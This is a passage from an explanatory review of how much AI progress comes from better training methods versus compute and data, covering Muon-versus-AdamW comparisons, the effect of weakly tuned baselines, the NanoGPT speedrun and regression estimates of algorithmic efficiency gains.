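Calculating U and V exactly would be slow. The version that Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, tested scales M down and then applies this formula five times:

X → 3.4445X − 4.7750(XXᵀ)X + 2.0315(XXᵀ)²X

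The formula keeps the directions and changes each strength x to 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵. A strength of 0.1 becomes 0.34 after one round and 0.99 after two, then stays between about 0.7 and 1.1 for the remaining rounds.

### When plain gradient descent keeps up with Adam

Researchers had reported that Transformer language models wouldn't train with plain gradient descent. In *Is your batch size the problem?*, Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025) looked for conditions under which they would. They trained a Transformer with 160 million weights on 1.3 billion tokens, tuning the learning rate and momentum for both optimizers. The table gives the perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss), so lower is better.

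| Passages per batch | Gradient descent with momentum | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 30.76 | 28.77 |
| 256 | 33.08 | 28.20 |
| 1,024 | 65.94 | 29.36 |

All the runs trained on the same amount of text, so those with the largest batch took a sixteenth as many steps as those with the smallest. A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient, which helped Adam make more progress per step but barely helped gradient descent. In longer runs with batches of only 8 and 16 passages, gradient descent ended with better results than Adam on models with 410 million and 1 billion weights.

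Adam's compute-equivalent gain therefore depends on the batch size, and can be large, small or even below 1. Developers of large models can't just use tiny batches, because they need to spread each batch over many chips. Much of Adam's value comes from letting more chips work at once, which a FLOP count doesn't capture. The gain of 1.67 that Gundlach and colleagues measured for AdamW over plain gradient descent might have been quite different at another batch size.

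### How a weak baseline inflates a gain

If the old method needs k times as much compute with careless settings as with good ones, and the new method's true gain is f, researchers who tune only the new method will measure a gain of kf. For language models, k can easily be large. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* that with a scaling exponent of 0.05, a 2% difference in loss corresponds to a 40% difference in compute.

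Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* that the GPT-3 training recipe, which several groups had used to test new optimizers, was a weak baseline. Retuning only the learning rate made a model with 100 million weights train up to twice as fast. Several of those groups had claimed a twofold speedup for their own optimizers.

Failing to retune the old method can also distort how a gain appears to change with scale. In *Tune the Baseline First*, Xin (2026) tested a version of Muon that weakens weight decay as training proceeds. With the same settings for both versions, the new one saved a factor of 1.52 in compute. After Xin tuned each separately, the saving fell to 1.03. As the models grew from 1.9 to 15 million active weights, the untuned difference in loss shrank by about a third, but the tuned difference grew by over 40%. From the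 untuned results alone, one would have expected the advantage to disappear in large models. The tuned trend is tentative because it rests on three very small model sizes, with only one run per setting at the larger two.

### Muon against a well-tuned AdamW

Wen and colleagues compared AdamW with ten rivals. For each optimizer, they changed one setting at a time and kept whatever lowered the loss, until no change helped. They did this for models with up to 520 million weights, then extrapolated the best settings to models with 1.2 billion. Qiu and colleagues ran a similar comparison but tuned only the smallest model and used theoretical rules to adjust the settings for larger ones.

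| Study | Weights | Muon's saving over AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues (2025) | 0.4 to 1.5 billion | 2-fold |
| Wen and colleagues (2025) | 0.1 billion | up to 1.4-fold |
| Wen and colleagues (2025) | 1.2 billion | 1.1-fold |
| Qiu and colleagues | 0.19 to 1.4 billion | about 1.4-fold throughout |

The first row gives the original claim for Muon at scale. Wen and colleagues think that many such claims come from comparing against a poorly tuned AdamW. They also found that the gain shrinks as models grow, and they predict from fitted curves that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion weights.

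Qiu and colleagues dispute the decline, and their results suggest that the new method, Muon, may have been the badly tuned one. They found that Muon's weight decay should become weaker as networks get wider. When they instead adjusted Muon's settings by a rule that works well for AdamW, its gain at 1.4 billion weights fell below 1.1. Wen and colleagues had retuned only Muon's learning rate for larger models, because its other settings did not seem to need retuning at small sizes.

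*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from Wen's group, supports this explanation. When the group removed weight decay and held the overall size of each weight matrix fixed, Muon's gain over AdamW at 1.2 billion weights rose from about 10% to 20–30%, and it grew with longer training. A gain of 1.2 to 1.4 times at around a billion weights therefore seems more likely than 1.1 or 2.

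The ranking can also change with the batch size and with the stage at which researchers measure the result. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) ranked two refinements of Adam ahead of Muon, a result Wen and colleagues attribute largely to the benchmark's smaller batches. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) found that when the initial training used enough data, models trained with AdamW did better after fine-tuning (further training for a particular use) than models trained with Muon. Larger models reached that point with less data per weight.

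### Old networks with new training

Retuning has also overturned comparisons between network designs. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (2017), by Gábor Melis and colleagues, used an automatic search to tune standard LSTMs and several newer recurrent designs. On the Penn Treebank, a small collection of news text, the LSTM reached a perplexity of 58.3. The best published result for a network designed by a program was 62.4, with about twice as many weights. A month later, *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (2017) lowered the record by about a point, again with an ordinary LSTM.

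*Circling Back to Recurrent Models of Language* (2022) retrained a modified LSTM from 2019 and cut its loss from 1.149 to 1.127 bits per character with the same 24 million weights. This adds to the doubt about whether the LSTMs that researchers compared with Transformers were trained as well as they could have been.

In *ResNet strikes back* (2021), Ross Wightman, Hugo Touvron and Hervé Jégou did the same for ResNet-50, the residual network of 2015. The usual recipe gave it a one-guess accuracy of about 76% on ImageNet. Their best recipe raised this to 80.4%, but it made 600 passes through the photographs instead of about 90, so part of the improvement came from compute. A shorter version made 100 passes with smaller images, which required less arithmetic than the usual recipe, and still reached 78.1%.

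*ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), from DeepMind, tested whether convolutional networks fall behind when compute is plentiful. Vision transformers, which apply attention to patches of an image, had held many of the records, but their developers had often trained them on far more data. The DeepMind team trained convolutional networks on about 4 billion labelled images, using up to 110,000 core-hours on Google's chips. After fine-tuning, the best one reached 90.4% on ImageNet, about the same as vision transformers trained with similar amounts of compute. The networks used a 2021 design, so the result doesn't show that LeCun's 1998 design would have kept up.

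### Is better tuning an invention?

A better training recipe is arguably an invention. The 2021 recipe for ResNet-50 blended pairs of training photographs and used an optimizer that didn't exist in 2015. Because it succeeded with a similar amount of compute, some of the credit given to newer network designs belongs to newer recipes, not to compute. By contrast, anyone could have tried another learning rate for GPT-3 in 2020, and finding a better one took trial runs rather than a new idea.

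Easier tuning also saves compute, though a count of FLOP in the final run doesn't include that saving. Suppose a new optimizer has a gain of 1.1 but needs 20 more trial runs than the old one, each using 1% of the old method's final compute. The new optimizer saves 9% in the final run, but the extra trials add 20%, so total compute rises. An optimizer with no gain in the final run could still be worth using if it worked on the first try.

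The evidence on whether Muon is easier to tune is mixed. Wen and colleagues found that AdamW had four settings to readjust as models and data grew, while Muon had only the learning rate. When they fixed the size of the weight matrices, the best learning rate changed by a factor of only 1.4 across a wide range of network sizes, compared with 2 to 4 under ordinary weight decay. But Akhtar and colleagues found Muon more sensitive to its settings than AdamW. When they picked one setting at random from the 23 they had tried, Muon's loss over the course of training was on average 13.7% worse than with its best setting, and AdamW's was 7.5% worse. With ten tries, the gaps were only 0.7% and 0.1%.

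Training time can also differ from the FLOP count. In the same experiments, Muon gave language models with 18 and 34 million weights a lower loss than AdamW for the same amount of data, but a higher loss for the same training time, because its updates took more than half of that time on a single chip. Better software reduces this overhead, and it matters less in some larger systems. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) still found it in image-generating models with 1.3 to 15 billion weights, where Muon reached a lower final loss but AdamW reached the intermediate levels sooner.

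### Speed records for a small language model

Muon became known through the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The model starts from the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million weights, and has to reach a loss of 3.28 on eight H100 chips. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a factor of 31. In June, Wang (2026) reported a record of 77.34 seconds by the company Recursive.

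A factor of 31 over 77 records averages only about 4.5% per record. METR sorted the records by how original the ideas were. Simple or moderately difficult changes accounted for a factor of about 21, which leaves roughly 1.5 for deeper ideas, including Muon. Techniques imported directly from elsewhere gave a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing work 3.0, and ideas that originated in the contest 1.6. Much of the early progress thus came from applying known techniques to a weak starting point.

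The contest measures time, so its gains combine shifts of the curve with faster use of the chips. Switching to a new library for attention saved 30%, and Byrnes notes that just updating the programming framework PyTorch brought 9%. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists engineering changes that each saved half a second to three seconds, alongside similarly small changes to the network. According to two analyses cited by METR, FLOP efficiency has improved only 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year since the original GPT-2 of 2019.

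A separate track of the contest fixes the model and data and counts training steps, which isolates the effect of the optimizer. AdamW needed 5,625 steps and a tuned Muon needed 3,325, an apparent 1.7x speedup. Holding the size of the weight matrices fixed cut Adam's count to 4,875 but didn't change Muon's, so the speedup fell to 1.5x.

AI agents can now do much of this tuning. Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran agents on the speedrun and found them very good at searching for settings and combining known methods, but weak at finding new ideas without human records to build on.

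### Do the small gains survive at larger scale?

Muon did carry over from the speedrun to very large models. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) lists Kimi K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4, three leading Chinese models, among those trained with it. Their developers evidently thought Muon was worth using, but we can't tell from that how much compute it saved.

The larger direct comparisons are encouraging but less carefully tuned. Wen's group trained a model with 8 billion weights, using hand-chosen settings for both optimizers, and its version of Muon reached a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), Khona, Vavre and colleagues at the chipmaker NVIDIA trained a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion weights, 8 billion of them active, on a trillion tokens. Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW even with batches twice as large. It averaged 63.5 on coding tests, compared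 with 59.0 for AdamW, but 80.8 on mathematics, compared with 84.0. Khona and colleagues set Muon's learning rate by matching the size of its updates to AdamW's, a rule that Qiu and colleagues consider incorrect, so the comparison may understate Muon's advantage.

The value of most of the other speedrun records at scale is unknown. METR warns that training a model with 124 million weights probably differs a great deal from training one with over 100 billion, and it expects tricks that help only at small scale not to transfer. An improvement of a few percent is also hard to confirm in a large model, because a slightly wrong learning rate could hide it or make it appear when the method is no better.

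## Statistical estimates of how much each factor contributed

To estimate how much improved methods contributed to a whole field's progress over a decade, researchers collect the published results of hundreds of models and fit an equation that relates performance to compute, data and date. Experiments on a single optimizer or network design can't show this. Estimates from the fitted equations differ enormously, partly because the data are poor and partly because the equations measure different things.

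### Dividing credit when compute and method interact

Suppose a system makes errors on 40% of cases. More compute alone would reduce that to 30%, a new method alone to 36%, and both together to 16%. Each change's share of the 24-point improvement depends on which change one counts first.

| Order | Credit to compute | Credit to method |
|---|---|---|
| Compute first | 10 points | 14 points |
| Method first | 20 points | 4 points |
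| Average (Shapley value) | 15 points | 9 points |

Made separately, the two changes add 10 and 4 points. Making both adds another 10 points, which the Shapley value, a method from game theory, splits equally between them.

The Shapley shares always add up to the total and don't depend on the order in which the factors are added. But the equal split is a convention, and the new method should count for 4 points rather than 9 in a forecast that assumes fixed compute.

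### Image recognition

Erdil and Besiroglu applied this approach to 124 models tested on ImageNet. They assumed that accuracy is the product of two sigmoids, one for effective compute and one for effective data, and they fitted this formula for effective compute on a logarithmic scale:

effective compute = constant + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

One year of progress in methods adds about as much as multiplying compute by 2.8. The nine-month halving time and its wide interval of 4 to 25 months come from refitting the equation to resampled data. There was no clear sign that newer methods also needed fewer images.

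They then calculated Shapley shares for pairs of well-known networks. ResNeXt-101 is a 2016 refinement of the residual network, and BiT-L is a much larger residual network that Google trained in 2019 on far more photographs.

| From | To | Methods | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | none added |
| AlexNet | BiT-L | 41% | 47% | 12% |
| ResNet-50 | BiT-L | 31% | 47% | 22% |
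| ResNeXt-101 | BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

The share credited to better methods fell from 65% to 25% mainly because developers increased compute and data much faster in the later period. The fall doesn't show that invention slowed down, because the equation assumes that methods improve at a constant pace, and the two networks in each of the first and last rows are about three years apart. Erdil and Besiroglu warn that they had too few models to tell whether the pace of invention changed.

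### Language models

Ho and colleagues (2024) collected more than 400 language models and had enough information to use 231 of them. They measured performance by the loss on Wikipedia articles and on the Penn Treebank. They tried about 90 versions of their equation and judged each by how well it predicted models left out of the fit.

Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halves about every eight months. Their original 95% interval was roughly 5 to 14 months. The version published at the NeurIPS conference gives a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months.

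The often-quoted 22,000-fold gain comes from extrapolating this trend from 2014 to 2023. (Gundlach and colleagues quote it for 2012 to 2023.) At one halving every 7.5 months, nine years contain 14.4 halvings, and 2^14.4 is about 22,000. Ho and colleagues did not observe even a 10,000-fold gain in their data.

Small errors in the halving time compound over nine years. The equation that Ho and colleagues prefer in the published version has a halving time of 6.1 months, which would make the gain about 210,000-fold. The ends of their wider interval, 1.7 and 22.5 months, would make it more than 10¹⁹-fold and 28-fold. Ho and colleagues also compared models of similar performance directly and found halving times of 11 to 17 months, which would mean a gain of between 80 and 900 times.

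The published version also gives these Shapley shares, which don't add up to exactly 100%:

| From | To | Larger network | More text | Better methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) | LSTM (2016) | 17% | 40% | 44% |
| Recurrent network (2012) | GPT-3 | 50% | 26% | 24% |
| LSTM (2016) | Transformer (2018) | 83% | 0% | 18% |
| Transformer (2018) | GPT-2 (2019) | 57% | 38% | 5% |

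Ho and colleagues arrive at a share of 60–95% for compute by counting both larger networks and more text as compute. The third row shows a weakness of their approach. The field replaced the LSTM with the Transformer between that row's two models, yet the share for better methods is only 18%. The equation behind these shares has no term for the Transformer and represents better methods only as a smooth improvement over time.

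### Compute and methods rose together

The estimates depend on models that departed from the trend in compute growth, such as small models from recent years. If compute had grown exactly fourfold every year, a model's date would determine its compute, and no regression could separate their effects. Ho and colleagues list the correlation between date and compute among the main limitations of their study.

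Gains that grow with compute make the problem worse, because an equation with fixed exponents counts much of that growth as progress over time. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that rising compute may explain most of the measured trend.

In some older areas of computing, researchers have separated the contributions of hardware and software by experiment. SAT solvers are programs that look for a way to satisfy a long list of logical conditions. Ho and colleagues describe a study in which researchers ran 2019 solvers on 1999 hardware and early-2000s solvers on 2019 hardware. Both combinations solved about the same number of problems, so software and hardware had contributed about equally. The equivalent test for the largest language models would mean spending a modern training budget on an obsolete method, and nobody has run it.

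Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raises a separate objection. The equation that Ho and colleagues used assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. In reality some are ahead, and they decide how much compute and data to use knowing how good their methods are. Whitfill simplifies the equation to

ln L = ln B − β ln D − β_year × t − βε

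D is the amount of data, t is time, and ε is the unobserved quality of a developer's methods compared with others of the same year. The rate of progress is β_year/β. If developers with better methods also use more data, the regression will attribute some of the benefit of their methods to data, making β too high and the estimated rate of progress too low. But a developer that is already ahead might not collect more data, which would make β too low and the estimated rate too high.

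In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45% a year appeared as 16.5% when the correlation between data and quality was 0.5, and as 93% when it was −0.5.

Whitfill compares exponents to argue that the published rate is too high. Controlled experiments that keep the method the same give a β of around 0.37, while Ho and colleagues estimated 0.04. As a first approximation, this suggests that they overstated the rate of progress by a factor of nine. If so, the halving time would be six years instead of eight months, and the gain would be threefold instead of 22,000-fold.

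The full correction is hard to believe, because Gundlach and colleagues measured a 7.9-fold gain from LSTMs to modern Transformers even in very small networks. The exponents also aren't quite comparable, because the experimental value comes from a formula with a term for irreducible loss, which Ho and colleagues generally left out. Leaving it out lowers β, since total loss falls more slowly than reducible loss. It should lower β_year as well, and Ho and colleagues report that including the term made no practical difference to their halving time.

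The simulations are therefore stronger evidence than the factor of nine. They show that the bias could be large, but not which direction it goes. Anson Ho, one of the study's lead authors, calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

### Estimates from newer models

*Rosetta Stone* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) tried to avoid the overlap by measuring the effect of compute separately. Meta trained each generation of its LLaMA language models in several sizes with the same recipe, so differences within a generation should come from compute alone. Across three generations, capability rose by an average of 0.168 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. Among the most capable models at each date, the part of capability that compute didn't explain rose by 0.297 points a year. That yearly gain is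 equivalent to multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

This design is better, but the compute slope comes from only 12 models. The slope for LLaMA 2 implies a 4-fold yearly gain, and the slope for LLaMA 3.1 implies a 20-fold gain. The full range of estimates is 1-fold to 50-fold. The calculation also assumes that Meta's slope applies to every developer.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, allowed for differences between developers. They studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. They converted each score p, adjusted for guessing, to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and fitted

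log-odds = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The period effect stands for methods that the whole field shares. It was 0.692 higher in the last period than in the first, which is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(0.692/0.789), or 7.5. Developers differed in efficiency by a factor of up to 61. Among models from the same developer, the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as the 10th.

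The table shows what each part of the equation contributed in two comparisons. The middle column covers the rise in the best score, from 30.2% to 84.6%. The last column compares two models with similar, modest scores, both from major developers.

| Change in log-odds due to | Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared methods | +0.7 | +0.7 |
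| Developer's own methods | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Compute at the frontier rose nearly 5,000-fold, which alone would have raised the score by more than it actually rose. For models with a modest score, better methods made up for a 50-fold cut in compute. When Mertens and colleagues included small developers, the compute needed to reach that modest score fell by a factor of nearly 8,000.

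The 5,000-fold figure is probably too high. It relies on an outside estimate that GPT-4.5 took about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train, eight times as much as Grok 4, even though Grok 4 was still the largest known training run in mid-2026. If GPT-4.5 used no more than Grok 4, compute rose by at most about 630-fold, which at the same slope would still contribute 2.2 of the 2.5 points. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the models whose compute estimates came from that source, and compute remained the main cause of progress at the frontier.

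The 7.5-fold gain from shared methods is less certain. All of it appeared between the first and second periods. It also depends on model size. In separate regressions for major developers' smaller and larger models, the same formula gives gains of 1.7-fold and 51-fold, respectively. This difference could arise because gains grow with compute or because the largest models' compute was overestimated. Each regression also included only 61 models.

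The 8,000-fold fall in required compute also needs careful interpretation, because some small models are trained to imitate larger ones, a method called distillation. The usual calculation leaves out the large model's compute. Epoch AI's article gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original BERT's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability, but it doesn't show that anyone could have first reached that capability with so little.

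### Better methods or better data?

Most of these estimates for language models count better training text as an improvement in method. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argued that better data accounts for most of the progress attributed to better methods. Alibaba's Qwen3 models have nearly the same design and training setup as Llama 2 but perform far better, which Millidge attributed almost entirely to data that is more plentiful and much closer to the test tasks. He admitted that he had little detailed evidence and proposed an experiment that would train models using old and new methods on both old and new data.

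Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026) estimated the separate contributions of newer data and newer model recipes. They took one public recipe and one public dataset for each of seven stages between 2019 and 2025, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 and from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. They trained the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and scored them on ten fairly easy tests, since loss isn't comparable between models trained on different text. Newer data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0 and newer recipes a gain of 3.7.

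Patel and Han describe the gains as mostly independent, because a model that adds a separate effect for each recipe and each dataset explains 88% of the variation in test scores. Measured in compute, however, the gains overlap considerably. The separate gains of 12.0-fold and 3.7-fold multiply to 44-fold, but using the newest recipe and dataset together gave only a 15-fold gain over six years, or 1.57-fold a year.

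The order of counting matters here too. If both separate gains are measured from the 2019 combination, data accounts for 92% of the joint gain on a logarithmic scale when counted first and 52% when counted second. The Shapley average is 72%, so data still has much the larger share.

As Patel and Han acknowledge, the result may not hold for large models, where filtering helps less and many inventions mattered mainly because they made training possible. The choice of tests also matters. The Pile, a varied collection that includes code and legal opinions, did worse than the older OpenWebText on Patel and Han's mostly multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, but coding tests might have ranked the datasets differently.

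Hans Gundlach is more skeptical about data in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*. He starts from the NanoGPT speedrun's gain of about 1.6-fold a year at fixed data and model size, and estimates that including data raises it to about 2.2-fold. But much of the added gain may come from using data better, since the original GPT-2 probably trained on its text about ten times, while newer versions train on fresh text once. Gundlach suspects that data quality alone contributed a factor of only 2 to 4 over the period, though he finds the data explanation more convincing for specialized tests.

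If Patel and Han are right, "better methods" is a misleading name for much of what the regressions measure. Filtering web text shifts the curve, but it is a different kind of progress from inventing the Transformer. Most of the datasets Patel and Han tested were selected from the same web crawl, and there is a limit to how much developers can improve such a selection.

### What each estimate holds fixed

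MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (December 2025) gave a far higher estimate. It tracked the least compute any model had used to reach each of several capability levels between 2023 and 2025. That amount fell 16-fold a year by one way of averaging and 60-fold by another. The table compares this with the other estimates.

| Estimate | Held fixed | Free to improve | Gain |
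|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Compute and number of images | Image-recognition methods | 2.5-fold a year |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Network size and amount of text | Methods and quality of text | about 3-fold a year |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Compute | Methods, data and some post-training | 6-fold a year |
| Mertens and colleagues | Compute and developer | Whatever the whole field shares | 7.5-fold in about 20 months |
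| MIRI | Capability, using the cheapest model | Everything, including post-training | 16- to 60-fold a year |
| Gundlach | Loss, data and a small network | Design, optimizer and settings | 1.6-fold a year |
| Patel and Han | Compute, at 10¹⁹ FLOP or less | Public recipes and web datasets | 1.57-fold a year |

Estimates from recent models are higher partly because of post-training, the further training a model receives after it has learned from general text, for example to follow instructions or reason through problems. Tracking the cheapest model at each date raises the estimate further, because it selects the most efficient developer and any models that learned from larger ones. The lowest estimates come from small networks, where gains that grow with compute have little effect.

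So the cost of a known capability can fall 60-fold in a year even if the frontier advances mainly through compute. The cheapest models are useful for estimating how soon a smaller company could copy today's best model, but the comparison between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5 is more useful for explaining how the best model got so good.

Anson Ho's best guess, in Epoch AI's article, is that efficiency improves about 10-fold a year when post-training is included, with an 80% range of 2- to 50-fold. He doubts that new algorithms alone could explain this rate and thinks better data and gains that grow with compute are both important. Researchers would have to measure the same improvements at several scales to separate these factors, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) recommends. Patel and Han's largest runs used about a fifty-millionth of Grok 4's compute.

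## Whether the inventions themselves depended on compute

Researchers find better methods largely by running experiments, and experiments take compute. They may also need large training runs to recognize a good idea, and the chips on the market may suit some ideas better than others. Statistical estimates divide progress between compute and better methods as if they were separate causes. If growing compute brought about many of the inventions, some of the progress credited to methods should be credited to compute.

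### Ideas older than their hardware

Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, argues that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Her main example is the neural network. She dates backpropagation to 1963, with two later reinventions, and deep convolutional networks to 1982, but deep networks were not widely accepted until about three decades later. Ordinary processors lose time moving data to and from memory, which slows the huge number of identical multiplications that neural networks need. In 2012, Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognize cats. A year later, another team did the same with two cores and four graphics cards.

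The rectified linear unit (ReLU) is older still. Kunihiko Fukushima used it in a layered model of vision in 1969, more than 40 years before AlexNet. Unsuitable chips can't directly explain that delay, since ReLU just sets negative numbers to zero, which is one of the simplest operations for a processor. But ReLU mainly helps deep networks, which few people could train at the time. Mixtures of experts go back to 1991, as Sanderson, Foley and colleagues note in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), but became important only in very large language models. Researchers evidently came up with both ideas without modern compute, though they may have needed it to see how useful the ideas were.

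Batch normalization and residual connections look like better examples of inventions that compute brought about. Both date from 2015, when researchers training networks with tens of layers were running into new problems. Residual connections made no difference to the final accuracy of an 18-layer network, so someone working with five layers would have had no reason to add them.

Even so, the idea behind residual connections had appeared much earlier. A recurrent network that reads 100 words passes its signal through 100 steps, so researchers working on small recurrent networks ran into the vanishing signal long before anyone built a 100-layer image network. The LSTM of 1997 deals with it by adding new content to an old state, much as a residual connection adds a layer's output to its input.

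Hooker thinks hardware still favors some ideas. Capsule networks, a 2017 alternative to convolutional networks, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on graphics cards and Google's chips. A new chip takes two to three years and $30–80 million to develop, so chipmakers design for methods that are already popular. Hooker admits it is hard to know whether a neglected idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

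The Transformer suits graphics cards far better than the LSTM does, but that can't be the only reason it won, because it is also well ahead in comparisons that count only FLOP. Hardware fit may still have had an indirect effect, because researchers spent years tuning the Transformer, which ran well, and had little reason to tune the LSTM.

### How much compute inventors used

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 innovations used in two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used for the experiments in each original paper. The Transformer experiments took an estimated 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight graphics cards, about 85 times Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate for training AlexNet. In 2012, fifteen machines like the one that trained AlexNet could have run them in about a month, if the experiments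 had fit in memory and someone had known what to try.

Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations. Most of these are ways to divide the same calculation among many chips, so their inventors could check them without training a whole model. The inventors still needed the chips, and one team used hardware equivalent to about 480 of Nvidia's H100s.

For the other innovations, the compute used grew 2.5-fold a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.9 to 3.4. Barnett then asked how many of the 36 would have been possible under a cap. About half used no more compute than training GPT-2 did, and about half used no more hardware than eight H100s. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow progress in methods dramatically.

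This conclusion counts every innovation equally, however valuable it was. The GPT-2 cap would have allowed the Transformer but not the work behind Chinchilla scaling, which took 10²³ FLOP. It would also have ruled out a larger share of later innovations, including all eight from 2024, whereas most of those from before 2020 fall below it. Barnett projects that by 2028 the median innovation with non-negligible compute would use about 10²⁴ FLOP.

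The compute a team used may differ greatly from the compute it needed. Barnett's totals are too low because they leave out failed experiments, earlier work that the inventors built on and later tests at larger scale. But researchers with fewer chips would probably have run smaller experiments and stopped unpromising ones sooner.

AI companies behave as if experiments were worth a lot of compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) extends the finding to the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. But these companies were buying compute rapidly, so their spending doesn't show how much they would have discovered with less compute.

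### Can researchers make up for missing compute?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to answer this from the choices of four companies, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that time. If the two can easily replace each other, companies should have shifted strongly towards compute. Whitfill and Wu estimated

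ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

K is research compute, H is the number of employees, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage by which compute per employee rises when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. If σ is above 1, extra research labor can largely make up for missing compute. If it is below 1, a shortage of compute eventually stops extra labor from helping.

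They found σ = 2.58, which suggests that researchers can substitute for compute quite easily. They then tried a second model, in which researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest current models, so the same research compute is enough for fewer experiments as models grow. The second model gave σ = −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that adding researchers achieves nothing without more experiments.

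The data can't show which model is right, partly because there are only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second model, this assumption makes the number of large experiments the same for every company and year, and they acknowledge that the result could be badly wrong if the ratio changed. The 90% estimate for OpenAI in 2024 implies a ratio of research to training compute of nine to one instead of one to three, though the two sources may classify compute differently.

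*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a September 2026 paper co-written by Whitfill and Wu, calls their earlier findings inconclusive. It proposes giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute or, more cheaply, asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. The question is also changing, because AI agents now do some of the research, which makes part of the labor a use of compute. The paper quotes a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute spent on running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

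### Do small experiments reveal good ideas?

Sanderson and colleagues make a distinction similar to the one between scale-invariant and scale-dependent gains, but they call the inventions compute-independent and compute-dependent. From published results, they estimate that two compute-dependent inventions, the Transformer and mixtures of experts, gave 20- to 50-fold and 7- to 11-fold gains respectively. They estimate a gain of about 1.7-fold each for rotary position codes and layer normalization, which they class as compute-independent.

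They tested part of this scheme by training two sizes of a GPT-2-like network for 50,000 steps. For each change, they compared how many steps the altered and original networks needed to reach the same loss. The table also includes two ways to make attention more efficient. In multi-query attention, parallel copies of the attention mechanism share their keys and values. In sparse attention, each token attends to only some of the earlier tokens.

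| Change | Gain at 50 million weights | Gain at 110 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position codes | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, with FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

A researcher with only the smaller network would have rejected the last two changes. But this is weak evidence that they become valuable at scale, because neither gain exceeds 1 even in the larger network. The supposedly compute-independent gains also shrank considerably. The numbers are also not quite consistent, because both forms of attention reached a lower loss than the unaltered version in the larger network, which by the researchers' definition should give a gain of at least 1.

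Other experiments suggest that small models were enough to reveal the Transformer's advantage. The smallest comparison by Gundlach and colleagues was at around 10¹⁵ FLOP, less compute than Cireşan's largest digit network used in 2010. At that scale, even the older Transformer needed only about a sixth of the LSTM's compute.

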